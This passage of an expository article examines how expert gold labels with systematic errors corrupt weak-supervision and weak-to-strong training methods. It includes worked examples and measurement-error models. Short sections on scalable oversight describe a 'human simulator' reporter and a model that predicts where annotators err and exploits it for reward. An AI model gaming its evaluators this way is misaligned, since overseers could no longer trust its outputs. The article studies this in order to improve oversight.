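# Human expert labels as weak supervision on tasks beyond expert ability

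## Gold labels and the limit of expert ability

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labeled examples, such as proposed answers marked "correct" or "incorrect". Good labels are expensive, so developers often collect many cheap, unreliable ones and use a small number of labels from human experts to correct their errors. Training on unreliable labels is called weak supervision. Using expert labels as corrections assumes that the experts are right, which is fair for photographs of cats but doubtful for tasks so hard that experts cannot reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one.

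Suppose a company has 100,000 answers to research-level chemistry questions and wants to know which are correct. A small language model marks all of them, cheaply but often wrongly, and a panel of chemists then marks 400 by hand. The engineers compare the two sets of marks, find that the small model marks far too many long answers as correct, and use this pattern to relabel the whole collection. This probably improves the labels on long answers. But if 20 of the 400 answers concern a type of reaction that chemists in general misunderstand, and the panel marks all 20 wrongly, the engineers' method finds a second pattern that is as regular as the first. If the same 5% of the full collection concerns that reaction, the method can make some 5,000 labels match the chemists' mistake, including labels that the small model had got right.

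### Terms and a measure

The ground truth for an item is its correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. A gold label is a label, usually from a human expert, that a method treats as the ground truth. The chemists' 400 marks are gold labels, and the items they marked make up the trusted set. Twenty of these labels are wrong, and nothing in the data shows which ones. If the chemists made no other mistakes, the remaining 380 match the ground truth.

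A weak supervisor is a person or model whose labels train a more capable model although they are often wrong. The more capable model is the strong student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this pairing into an experiment at OpenAI. They trained a small model on ground truth and had it label fresh items, then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison they also trained the large model on ground truth, which gave a "strong ceiling". Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses:

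$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, and the PGR is 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1.

All three scores need an answer key. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that there will be no ground truth on tasks that humans cannot evaluate. PGR on those tasks has to be calculated against gold labels, which can distort it badly. For example, the same three models might be tested on a task with two possible labels, where the experts' key is wrong on 5% of the test items. If the weak supervisor makes the experts' mistake on all of those items while the student and the ceiling get them right, the supervisor scores 65% against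 the key, the student 67% and the ceiling 75%, so the PGR is 0.2 instead of 0.6. If the student had made the experts' mistake too, its real accuracy would have fallen to 67%, but its score against the key would have risen to 72% and its PGR to 0.7.

### Random and systematic error

The harm from wrong gold labels depends less on how many there are than on which items they affect. Nobody can predict random errors from the item, but systematic errors recur on a recognisable kind of item, so a model can learn them.

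For a task with two labels, let $p(x)$ be the probability that an expert mislabels item $x$. A model that predicts the gold labels as well as possible gives the more probable label on every item, so it is wrong wherever $p(x) > 1/2$. If experts mislabel every item with probability 0.1, $p(x)$ never exceeds 1/2, and a model with enough data can be right on every item. If they are always wrong on one tenth of the items and always right on the rest, the overall error rate is still 10%, but the best predictor of their labels is wrong on that entire tenth. More labels from the same experts would only reinforce those errors.

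Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, bring to labelling a model of measurement error that psychologists and survey researchers have long used:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the item's true label. The term $\beta_j$ stands for whatever makes the item hard for everyone, $\rho_i$ for the annotator's stable tendencies, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ for the circumstances of the moment. (Most labels are categories and cannot literally be added up, so the sum describes an underlying tendency to label correctly, which a further function converts into a probability.)

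Their examples come from fact-checking. An annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one time and false another because of tiredness or distraction, which is a random error. An annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. This error is systematic and will probably recur on similar claims.

Chew and colleagues fitted the model to 500 pairs of sentences on which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Errors varied most from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between occasions (0.22). The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, though this figure needs some caution because they derived their ambiguity flag from the annotations themselves. The study is good evidence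 that labelling errors have structure on an ordinary task. The more important limit here is that Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, so the study would have missed any mistake that all the annotators made, including the chemists' kind.

### What makes a task superhuman

Here, a superhuman task is one on which the best available experts cannot reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. The definition depends on whether they can judge an answer, not whether they can produce one. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh separates tasks people can do, tasks they cannot do but can evaluate, and tasks they can neither do nor evaluate. Factoring a very large number by hand is of the second kind. Nobody can do it, but anyone with a calculator can multiply the proposed factors to check them, so gold labels for factoring are reliable. In an example of the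 third kind from Burns and colleagues, a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and a person has to say whether it does what the user wanted and is safe to run.

Careless labelling is a different problem and is easier to fix. An expert who misreads a question at the end of a long day will usually get it right with more time or a second look. In the model above, that expert's error lies in $\sigma_{ijt}$. The chemists' errors do not, since they could mark the 20 answers again after a good night's sleep and give the same marks. An error by a hurried expert is therefore no evidence that a task is superhuman.

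Some tasks have no single right answer. One annotator finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, another does not, and both stand by their view when asked again. For such tasks, Chew and colleagues replace the single truth $\mu_j$ with a truth for each annotator, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how that person reads the item. They propose distinguishing these tasks from those with a single truth by having annotators judge one another's labels. If approval depends mostly on the item, a single truth is plausible. If it depends mostly on who is judging whom, several readings probably coexist. They expect most real tasks to show some of both.

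Expert disagreement alone does not show whether a task has a correct answer. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), a list of open problems from the company's alignment researchers, describes problems on which experts dispute the solution but agree that an objectively correct one exists. These count as superhuman tasks, at least until someone finds a way to check the answers. The argument below concerns only tasks like these, which have a correct answer.

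### The argument in steps

1. The gold labels in a trusted set are the judgements of human experts.
2. On a superhuman task, those judgements are often wrong.
3. Some of the errors are systematic.
4. Correction, meaning any use of a trusted set to relabel, reweight or filter a larger dataset, treats the gold labels as the ground truth.
5. So the corrected dataset inherits the experts' systematic errors.

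Premises 2 and 4 hold by definition, but whether a particular task is superhuman is an empirical question. Sandwiching, which tests oversight methods on non-experts and uses experts' labels as the answer key, also relies on the assumption in premise 4. Premise 1 describes a common practice, but it has exceptions. The argument does not apply where a proof checker or a laboratory experiment supplies the label.

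Premise 3 is the empirical one, and the argument depends mostly on it. Several recent works assert it. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when people check the work of more capable models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, goes further and defines "fuzzy tasks" as tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

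Measuring the errors is harder, because counting mistakes requires the true answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post connected with the UK AI Security Institute, proposes tolerating human errors up to some fraction ε and calls for assumptions about people that experiments can verify. A reader of the post asked how anyone could verify ε when, for many of the questions that matter, no true answers exist to compare with the human ones. The objection seems right for the hardest items. Researchers can still measure error on hard tasks whose answers have since become known and extrapolate from those, but the validity of the extrapolation is then a further assumption.

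The conclusion also depends on how the method uses the trusted set and how common the mistake is. A method that replaces only the 400 labels in the set does little damage beyond them. One that generalises from the set can spread only patterns that appear in it. If the misunderstood reaction made up one answer in a thousand, a random sample of 400 would most likely include none, and whether the small model labelled those answers correctly would depend on other factors. Inheritance is therefore a matter of degree, and is worst for mistakes common enough to appear in a small sample and regular enough for the method to pick up.

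The argument also doesn't establish what a strong student will learn from the corrected data. Burns and colleagues point out that a student could simply imitate its supervisor, including the supervisor's errors. They hope that a large pretrained model already represents the task well and needs the labels only to bring out that ability. Ansh observes that supervised learning has relied heavily on labellers more capable than the model, but reports a similar hope, that the structure of the data could be easier to learn than the labeller's biases. The student may therefore not repeat the chemists' mistake. But the mistake would remain in the labels, so anyone who grades the student on them will mark it wrong where it avoids the mistake.

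### Early statements of the worry

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, described this worry before the experiments, using a hypothetical vault. An AI system guards a diamond in the vault, and a predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine. To catch these plans, the builders train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers for scenes simple enough for them to follow.

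Two different reporters could fit the training answers. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's internal picture of events into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. They give the same answers on every scene that people judge correctly and different answers where people would be fooled. If the training answers contain even one mistake, the human simulator fits them better, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues write that, in one sense, the direct translator therefore requires data with zero systematic error. They credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier version of the point, that the best predictor of a person's labels will always include a model of that person.

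They nevertheless considered data quality the lesser problem, because training might produce the human simulator even on perfect data and because they saw promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors. These included penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. They also thought that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, training could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. All of this depends on a good supply of questions that people can answer confidently and correctly. A company that asks its chemists to mark research-level answers no longer has that supply, and the chemists may well be confident about the 20 they get wrong.

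Yudkowsky's own best-known statement is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Human raters, he wrote, make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns the errors too. He concluded that a system which perfectly learned and maximised the rewards people assign would kill them. That conclusion needs strong further assumptions about how such a system would act, but the claim about raters does not. The claim about raters is in effect premise 3, and he gave no measurements to support it.

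Anthropic uses $R$ for the reward signal available for training, such as whether human annotators judge an answer correct, and $R^*$ for the inaccessible signal that tracks whether it actually is correct. In the chemistry case, the panel's marks are $R$ and the ground truth is $R^*$. The gap between them sometimes does not matter for training, but it does once a model is sophisticated enough to predict $R - R^*$, that is, to foresee where the annotators will go wrong, because it can then earn reward with answers that merely look right to them. Anthropic compares this to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher and learns to give answers that earn high marks, although the student knows they are flawed. The researchers propose studying the problem in testbeds with a known $R^*$, which limits the experiments to tasks where someone already has the true answers.

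## Correcting a dataset with wrong expert labels

Engineers can use a trusted set of expert labels to estimate how often each weak label is wrong, to train a model that produces new labels, or to decide which weak labels to keep. These methods work well when the expert labels are correct. When some are wrong, the damage depends on the method and on how the experts' errors relate to those in the weak labels.

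### Estimating a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix records how often items of each class receive each label. If the weak labels call 30% of shirts "jacket", the row for shirts has 0.3 in the column for jackets. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, estimate this matrix from a trusted set and use it to train a better classifier. They call the method gold loss correction:

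1. They train a classifier on the weak labels, so that it gives the probability of each weak label for any item.
2. They take every trusted item with gold label $i$ and average the classifier's predictions over those items. The average becomes row $i$ of the matrix $\hat{C}$, whose entry $\hat{C}_{ij}$ estimates the probability that an item of class $i$ receives weak label $j$.
3. They train a second model to predict the class itself. On weakly labelled items they multiply its prediction by $\hat{C}^\top$, which turns it into a forecast of the weak label, and they score the forecast. On trusted items they score the prediction directly against the gold label.

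One test by Hendrycks and colleagues comes close to the weak-to-strong setting, because the labels came from a poor classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, that classifier labelled 40% of the images correctly. When a tenth of the data had trusted labels, gold loss correction cut the final model's error from 25.9% to 19.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the weak labels were only 7% accurate. When a quarter of the data had trusted labels, the error fell from 56.9% to 40.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that the trusted labels were true, which was reasonable because people can recognise the objects in these photographs.

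To see what the method learns when they are not, let $g$ be the gold label and $w$ the weak label of an item $x$. Suppose that the weak label depends on the item only through the gold label, so that $P(w=j \mid g=i, x) = C_{ij}$ for every item. Summing over the possible gold labels gives

$$P(w=j \mid x) = \sum_i C_{ij}\,P(g=i \mid x), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_w(x) = C^\top p_g(x).$$

Let $q(x)$ be the second model's prediction. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the forecast $C^\top q(x)$ equals the actual probabilities of the weak labels. At that point

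$$C^\top q(x) = p_w(x) = C^\top p_g(x),$$

and if $C$ is invertible, $q(x) = p_g(x)$. The model has learned $P(\text{gold} \mid x)$. The truth appears nowhere in the derivation, so nothing pulls the model towards $P(\text{truth} \mid x)$ where the two differ.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) proves the general result behind this, that training on noisy labels with an invertible matrix has the same optimum as training on clean ones. In the proof, "clean" labels are whichever labels the matrix starts from, which here are the experts' labels.

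The derivation also requires the estimate $\hat{C}$ to match $C$. With enough data, it does if each item fully determines its gold label. Experts who always give the same answer to the same item meet this condition even when the answer is wrong, so consistent mistakes cause no visible failure in the method.

For example, suppose a small model learned chemistry from the same textbooks as a panel of chemists, and its labels match the panel's 75% of the time on every kind of question. On a reaction that the panel always misjudges, 75% of the weak labels repeat the mistake. The second model can only predict that 75% by giving the panel's answer a probability of 1, so it ends up certain of a mistake that only 75% of the weak labels contain.

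The result is different if the weak labels depend on the true labels rather than the experts' labels. Suppose there are two equally common classes, each item's weak label has an 80% chance of being right, and the experts are wrong on a tenth of the items in each class. The estimated matrix then puts the weak labels' accuracy at 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). To match the weak labels, the second model would have to give the correct weak label a probability of 80%, but the matrix limits it to 74%, so it gets closest by being certain of the true label. Its predictions are therefore right despite the inaccurate matrix, whether the experts' errors are random or systematic. Gold loss correction passes on an expert mistake only where the weak labels tend to make it too, apart from what the model learns directly from the trusted items.

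### Relabelling from the trusted set

A more direct method is to train a model on the trusted set and let it label everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues compared gold loss correction with a version of this called distillation, which mixes the new labels with the old ones. Distillation needs many more gold labels. On CIFAR-100 with 5% of the data trusted, its error was 88.3%, worse than the 71.1% without any correction. With 25% trusted, its error was 39.7%, slightly better than gold loss correction. Unlike a single matrix, relabelling can also treat different kinds of item differently, which makes it more powerful but also better at learning the experts' systematic errors.

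An invented dataset with two possible labels shows the effect. It has two kinds of item, here called ordinary and misjudged. Within each kind, experts are equally likely to mislabel every item. The relabelling model has enough gold labels to learn the experts' usual answer on each item, and it uses that answer as the new label.

| | Share of items | Expert labels right | Weak labels right | New labels right |
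|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 80% | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| Misjudged items | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| All items | 100% | 80.4% | 70% | 80% |

Relabelling each item with the experts' usual answer corrects their occasional mistakes on ordinary items, where that answer is true, but lowers accuracy from 30% to 0% on misjudged items, where it is false. In a collection of 10,000 items, relabelling corrects 1,600 labels and makes 600 correct ones wrong.

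The engineers would see none of the 600. If they compared the new labels with the same experts' labels on items the model never saw, the two would match on 98% of ordinary items and 90% of misjudged ones, for a score of 96.4%. A model that was right on every item in the collection would score 80.4%.

Now suppose the experts still get 19.6% of labels wrong, but their errors are spread at random across all items. Their most common answer is then correct for every item, so the relabelling model can make no errors, and a student trained on its labels can reach 100% accuracy. That student would still match only 80.4% of held-out expert labels. Measured against those labels, the corrected dataset with no errors scores 16 points lower than the one with 20% errors, even though the experts are equally accurate in both cases.

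A single confusion matrix would fail on this dataset even with perfect gold labels. If the two labels are equally common and the weak labels err equally in both directions, the matrix implies that the weak labels are 70% accurate on every item. But on misjudged items only 30% of the weak labels are right, and the second model can predict that figure only by ruling out the true answer. It would therefore get every misjudged item wrong.

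### Reweighting and filtering

Other methods leave the weak labels as they are but let some count more in training. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a common version that gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. At each step, the algorithm makes a trial update to the model and measures the loss on the trusted set. It raises the weights of examples that help reduce that loss, lowers the weights of those that increase it, and then makes the actual update.

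With the two labels written as +1 and −1, the weight of example $i$ early in training changes roughly in proportion to

$$w_i \sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\, g_j,$$

where $w_i$ is its weak label, the sum runs over the trusted items with gold labels $g_j$, and $K$ measures how similar two items are to the network. An example therefore gains weight if its label matches the gold labels of similar trusted items. For very wide networks and well-separated classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that correctly labelled examples rise to a weight of 1 and wrongly labelled ones fall to 0. The guarantee lapses once the model fits the trusted set closely. In a test on handwritten digits, the weights of wrongly labelled examples then drifted slightly above zero.

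The proof assumes that the trusted labels are true, and Zhang and colleagues list the effect of a biased trusted set as an open question. Their formula suggests that if experts mislabel a cluster of similar items, the sum changes sign there, so correct weak labels in the cluster lose weight and wrong ones gain it. In the invented dataset, keeping only the weak labels that match the experts' usual answer would retain 78% of the items: 64% ordinary ones with true labels and 14% misjudged ones with false labels. The share of true labels would rise from 70% to 82%, but every remaining label on a misjudged item would be false.

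Reweighting can sometimes work without clean labels. *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?* (Ghosh and Lan, 2021) replaced the loss on the trusted set with one that tolerates label errors, such as mean absolute error, and on standard benchmarks it matched methods that use clean samples. Mean absolute error pushes a model towards the most common label for a given input, so it protects against errors that leave the true label in the majority. It would not protect against the errors on the misjudged items, where nine expert labels in ten are false.

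### How the signs of doubt disappear

If expert and weak-label errors in the invented dataset are independent within each kind of item, the two sets of labels disagree on about 21% of ordinary items and 34% of misjudged ones before correction. In a trusted set of 400, that is roughly 68 disagreements on 320 ordinary items and 27 on 80 misjudged ones. An engineer who examined those 27 might notice a problem, because the weak label is right in about 22 of them. But the correction methods treat every disagreement as evidence against the weak label.

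The weak labels on misjudged items were split, with 70% for the false answer and 30% for the true one, but after relabelling they all give the false answer. A student trained on the split labels would tend to give the false answer a probability of about 0.7, which at least marks the item as uncertain, whereas training on the new labels would move that probability towards 1.

Some evidence of the misjudged items remains, because fresh expert labels would disagree with the new labels on 10% of them and only 2% of ordinary items. But nobody has sorted the items into these two groups, and anyone who did would most likely conclude that the experts are a little careless on the misjudged items.

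Validation then rewards the error. Take a model that is right on every ordinary item and on a fraction $f$ of the misjudged ones. Its true accuracy is $0.8 + 0.2f$, but its expected score against held-out expert labels is

$$0.964 - 0.16f.$$

For every ten points of real improvement the model makes on misjudged items, its validation score falls by 1.6 points. If the engineers use this score to choose between models or to decide when to stop training, they select against the models that no longer repeat the experts' mistake.

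### Whether flawed expert labels still help

Imperfect experts can still raise a dataset's average accuracy if they are more accurate than the weak labels. Here, their corrections raise it from 70% to 80%. All of the gain comes from ordinary items, where accuracy rises by 20 points, while accuracy on misjudged items falls by 30. This may be a good trade for a company that mostly encounters ordinary items, but it is a poor one if the company is training the model precisely because its experts cannot judge the other items correctly.

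The average depends on the mix of items. With the same accuracies on each kind, correction increases the number of true labels only if misjudged items make up less than 40% of the dataset. That share is likely to grow as a developer moves on to harder tasks. The validation score would still be 90% even if every item were of the misjudged kind, because it measures only how well the model predicts the experts' labels.

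How much accuracy the student loses also depends on what it would have learned without correction. If the 30% of weak labels that are correct on misjudged items are scattered at random, a student that simply learns the most common label gets those items wrong either way. Correction then reduces its accuracy little, though it removes the evidence of doubt. If the correct labels belong to a recognisable subgroup, the student could have learned them from the uncorrected data, but not after correction. The loss is greatest where most of the weak labels are correct. If 60% of them had been correct on misjudged items, the student that learns the most common label could have answered all of those items correctly before relabelling and none afterwards.

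### Statistical estimates

Researchers often want a number from their labels rather than a model, such as the share of correct answers in a collection. Prediction-powered inference combines a few gold labels with many automated predictions to estimate it. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) the estimator is, with slightly different notation,

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} f(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \bigl(z - \lambda f(x)\bigr).$$

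Here $z$ is the experts' verdict on an item, $f(x)$ is the automated prediction of that verdict, $L$ and $U$ are the numbers of items with and without gold labels, and $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count. The two terms in $f$ cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased for the average of $z$ however poor the predictions are, but any bias in the experts' verdicts remains. On the relabelled dataset above, the estimate would centre on an accuracy of 96.4%, when the true accuracy is 80%. Good predictions would only narrow the margin of error around 96.4%.

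The predictions need only a weak correlation with the gold labels to be useful. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu et al., 2025) showed that for normally distributed data, an adaptive version of the method beats using gold labels alone if this correlation is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of gold labels. For 400 labels, that is about 0.05. A predictor that shares the experts' mistakes meets this threshold more easily, because the correlation is measured against the gold labels.

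Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, measured how much label errors bias a closely related method. They simulated 50,000 records with known true labels, gave about a tenth of them to two simulated coders who made errors, and estimated how strongly one feature predicts the true label, a coefficient whose correct value was 1. When they treated the coders' majority vote as the true label, the estimate was at least 0.41 too low in every scenario, and none of the 95% confidence intervals from 1,000 runs per scenario contained the correct value. The vote did not help because both coders tended to err on the same difficult records. The bias was below 0.01 for a simpler quantity, the overall share of positive records, because false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled.

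Chew and Williams have an adjudicator, usually an expert, relabel a random part of the coders' work, and then correct the coders' labels towards the adjudicator's. This restored the intervals to about 95% coverage as long as the adjudicator was always right. They then made the adjudicator wrong on 5% of records, with errors three times as frequent where the feature was positive as elsewhere. The estimate came out 0.13 too low, and the intervals contained the correct value only 78% of the time. The experiment shows that the last reviewer's errors can still bias the estimate after expert review. It does not show how much of the bias came from the pattern in the errors, because random errors also weaken a coefficient of this kind and Chew and Williams did not test a 5% error rate without the pattern.

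Researchers can drop gold labels if they make another assumption. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels and assumes their errors are independent given the true label and other recorded information.

### Two filters for weak-to-strong training

The weak-to-strong experiments described earlier let a strong student learn from all of its supervisor's labels. Later researchers tried to remove the bad labels first. An early attempt, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024), filtered the labels without a trusted set. Guo and Yang asked the weak supervisor each question several times, reordering the answer options or rewording the question, and treated consistent answers as reliable. One version discards the half of the questions whose answers varied most, measured by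 entropy. Another keeps all the questions but gives more weight to the more frequent answers.

The results were mixed. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters supervised one with 13 billion on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Filtering raised the student's accuracy from 44.4% to 50.0%, close to the ceiling of 50.9%. But the filtered data included several answers to each question, and when Guo and Yang cut it to the same size as the unfiltered data, accuracy was only 44.6%. Filtering helped much more on everyday ethics questions, where accuracy rose from 67.2% to 81.3% with equal amounts of data. With Mistral-7B as the student, the full filtered set lowered MMLU accuracy from 50.9% to 45.8%.

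Guo and Yang argue that the method transfers easily to human annotators, since it needs only their repeated answers. They tested it only on language models, and for people the key assumption is doubtful. Suppose that repeated answers to each item in the invented dataset split in the proportions given there. The experts' answers on misjudged items would be 90% false, with an entropy of 0.33, and the weak labels on ordinary items would be 80% true, with an entropy of 0.50. Because the filter ranks answers with lower entropy as more reliable, it would rank the experts' false answers above the weak labels.

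Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small neural network, the trust function, to estimate from the weak supervisor's internal activations the probability that the supervisor's label is correct. They train it on a dataset with an answer key, apply it to a different dataset of the same format, and give the student only the labels with the highest scores. In one test, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion on general-knowledge questions. The student averaged 87.1%, compared with 86.0% when trained on randomly chosen weak labels and 87.0% when trained on ground truth. The method also worked on competition mathematics, where a supervisor that solved under 5% of the test problems raised a student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, close to the 27.4% reached with ground-truth training.

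These results are strong for tasks where a related task has a good answer key. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say the method needs labelled data, which they argue can come from easier, well-studied tasks. The trust functions carried over from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, but worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. They also favoured easier items. In the chess experiments, the puzzles they kept had lower difficulty ratings than randomly selected ones, so a student would be trained on fewer of the hard cases on which expert labels are most doubtful.

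The chess experiments also offer some evidence that a filter need not inherit the flaws of its answer key. About 5% of the moves that the trust function kept were wrong according to the dataset. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked these with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, many turned out to be better than the listed solution, and 66% led to a forced checkmate. Replacing them with the listed moves made the students slightly worse; the largest scored 43.6% instead of 44.1%. The trust function had learned from a flawed key without learning to reject all the good moves that the key missed. Those omissions probably had too little pattern for it to learn, which would fit the earlier contrast between random and systematic errors. But the researchers could recognise the good moves only because they had Stockfish, which is more reliable than the key.

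The choice of a cut-off raises the same difficulty. To decide how many labels to keep, Uzunoğlu and colleagues check a small labelled sample from the target task and compute an upper bound on the error rate among the labels above each score $\theta$:

$$U(\theta) = \hat{r}(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n(\theta)}}$$

Here $\hat{r}(\theta)$ is the error rate in the sample, $n(\theta)$ is the number of sampled items above the score, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. They keep as many labels as they can while the bound stays below a limit such as 10%. If experts label the sample, $\hat{r}(\theta)$ is the rate of disagreement with the experts. In the invented dataset, the weak labels that match the experts' usual answer disagree with individual expert labels 3.4% of the time. With 400 of these items in the sample and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 9.6%, so the labels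 pass even though 18% of them are false.

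## Why agreement cannot reveal shared errors

When nobody can verify the gold labels, a natural fallback is to have several people or models label the same items and measure their agreement. Statisticians have long had methods for estimating accuracy from agreement, many of them from medicine, where the true diagnosis is often unknown. These methods rely on an assumption about how the labellers' mistakes are related, and experts who learned a subject from the same books probably violate it.

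### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Suppose three people label items that have two possible answers. Person $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ on every item, whether or not the others are right. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j), \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2a_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

Three people form three pairs, so their agreement rates give three equations for three unknown accuracies, which can be solved without knowing any of the correct answers. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the three people must be right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, provided that they do better than chance.

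Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a fuller version for patient records. It allows any number of possible answers and estimates separate error rates for each observer. The procedure starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate how often each observer confuses one answer with another, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the numbers settle. The improved guess for an item is

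$$P(\text{truth}=c \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_i P(\text{label}_i \mid c).$$

Multiplying the observers' probabilities is correct only under conditional independence, which means that, given the true answer, one observer's mistake doesn't change the chance that another makes one. If two observers give an item the same wrong label, multiplying counts their labels as two separate pieces of evidence for that answer.

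Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests can be enough to estimate the error rates of both, if they are given to two groups of patients and the disease is more common in one group than in the other. With one group, the results fill a two-by-two table, which supplies three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the share of patients who are ill, and a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test. A second group supplies three more numbers. If the tests' error rates are the same in both groups, it adds only one unknown, the share of its patients who are ill, so there are six numbers for six unknowns.

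They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture found similar rates, 3.0% for the Mantoux test and 3.3% for the Tine test.

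Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Both of their own tests checked for a hardened patch of skin on the arm, so a patient whose skin did not react would probably test negative on both. The culture results suggest that this mattered little, but the method did not use them. Because all 362 patients were ill, the results also cannot show whether the tests shared false positives.

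The method could not have exposed the problem, because it has as many unknowns as numbers to fit. Some set of error rates will usually fit the data exactly, whether or not the tests' mistakes are independent. A second solution fits equally well, with the ill and the healthy swapped, so that a test that seemed mostly right is mostly wrong. Hui and Walter choose between the two solutions by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. If experts nearly always misjudge a type of question, this assumption selects the wrong solution.

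*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), a paper in veterinary statistics, lists conditional independence and equal error rates across groups among the method's assumptions. Both assumptions would be hard to defend for the chemists. The two groups might be easy and hard questions, which would probably differ in how many answers are correct, but the chemists would also make more mistakes on the hard ones.

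### Imperfect reference standards

Medical researchers often treat an established test as the truth and score the new one against it. In a review of methods for data with classification errors, Walter and Irwig describe the temptation to assume that a senior clinician's diagnosis is always accurate, "at least relative to junior students!" This assumption biases the estimated error rates for everyone else.

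A new test often looks worse than it is when scored against a flawed reference. If the reference wrongly calls some healthy people ill, a new test that correctly clears them seems to have missed cases. Hui and Walter note that treating a physician's diagnosis as correct inflates the apparent errors of a computer diagnosis scored against it.

An imperfect reference can also make a new test look better than it is. Suppose the test and the reference are each right on 80% of patients. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of patients (0.64 + 0.04), and the test looks 12 points worse than it is. If they are both wrong on the same 16% of patients, they agree on 92%, and the test looks 12 points better than it is. When only two results are possible, a test scores above its real accuracy whenever it repeats more than half of the reference's mistakes. A model trained on experts' labels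 and scored against labels from the same experts is at obvious risk of this.

### Two labellers who agree on 92% of items

The same figures show what goes wrong when neither labeller serves as the reference. Two chemists are each right on 80% of items. Both are right on 76%, both are wrong on 16%, and each is the only one right on 4%. They therefore agree on 92%. An analyst who assumes that they are equally accurate and that their mistakes are independent solves

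$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.92, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.84}}{2} \approx 0.958,$$

and reports an accuracy of 95.8%, almost 16 points too high. If the two labels are equally common, Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is 0.84, and a common rule of thumb counts that as almost perfect.

Many other accuracies would produce the same agreement:

| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Accuracy of each |
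|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 91.8% | 0.2% | 8% | 95.8% |
| The two chemists | 76% | 16% | 8% | 80% |
| No better than chance | 46% | 46% | 8% | 50% |
| Usually wrong | 16% | 76% | 8% | 20% |

If $d$ is the share of items on which two labellers disagree and $s$ the share on which both are wrong, their average accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{d}{2} - s.$$

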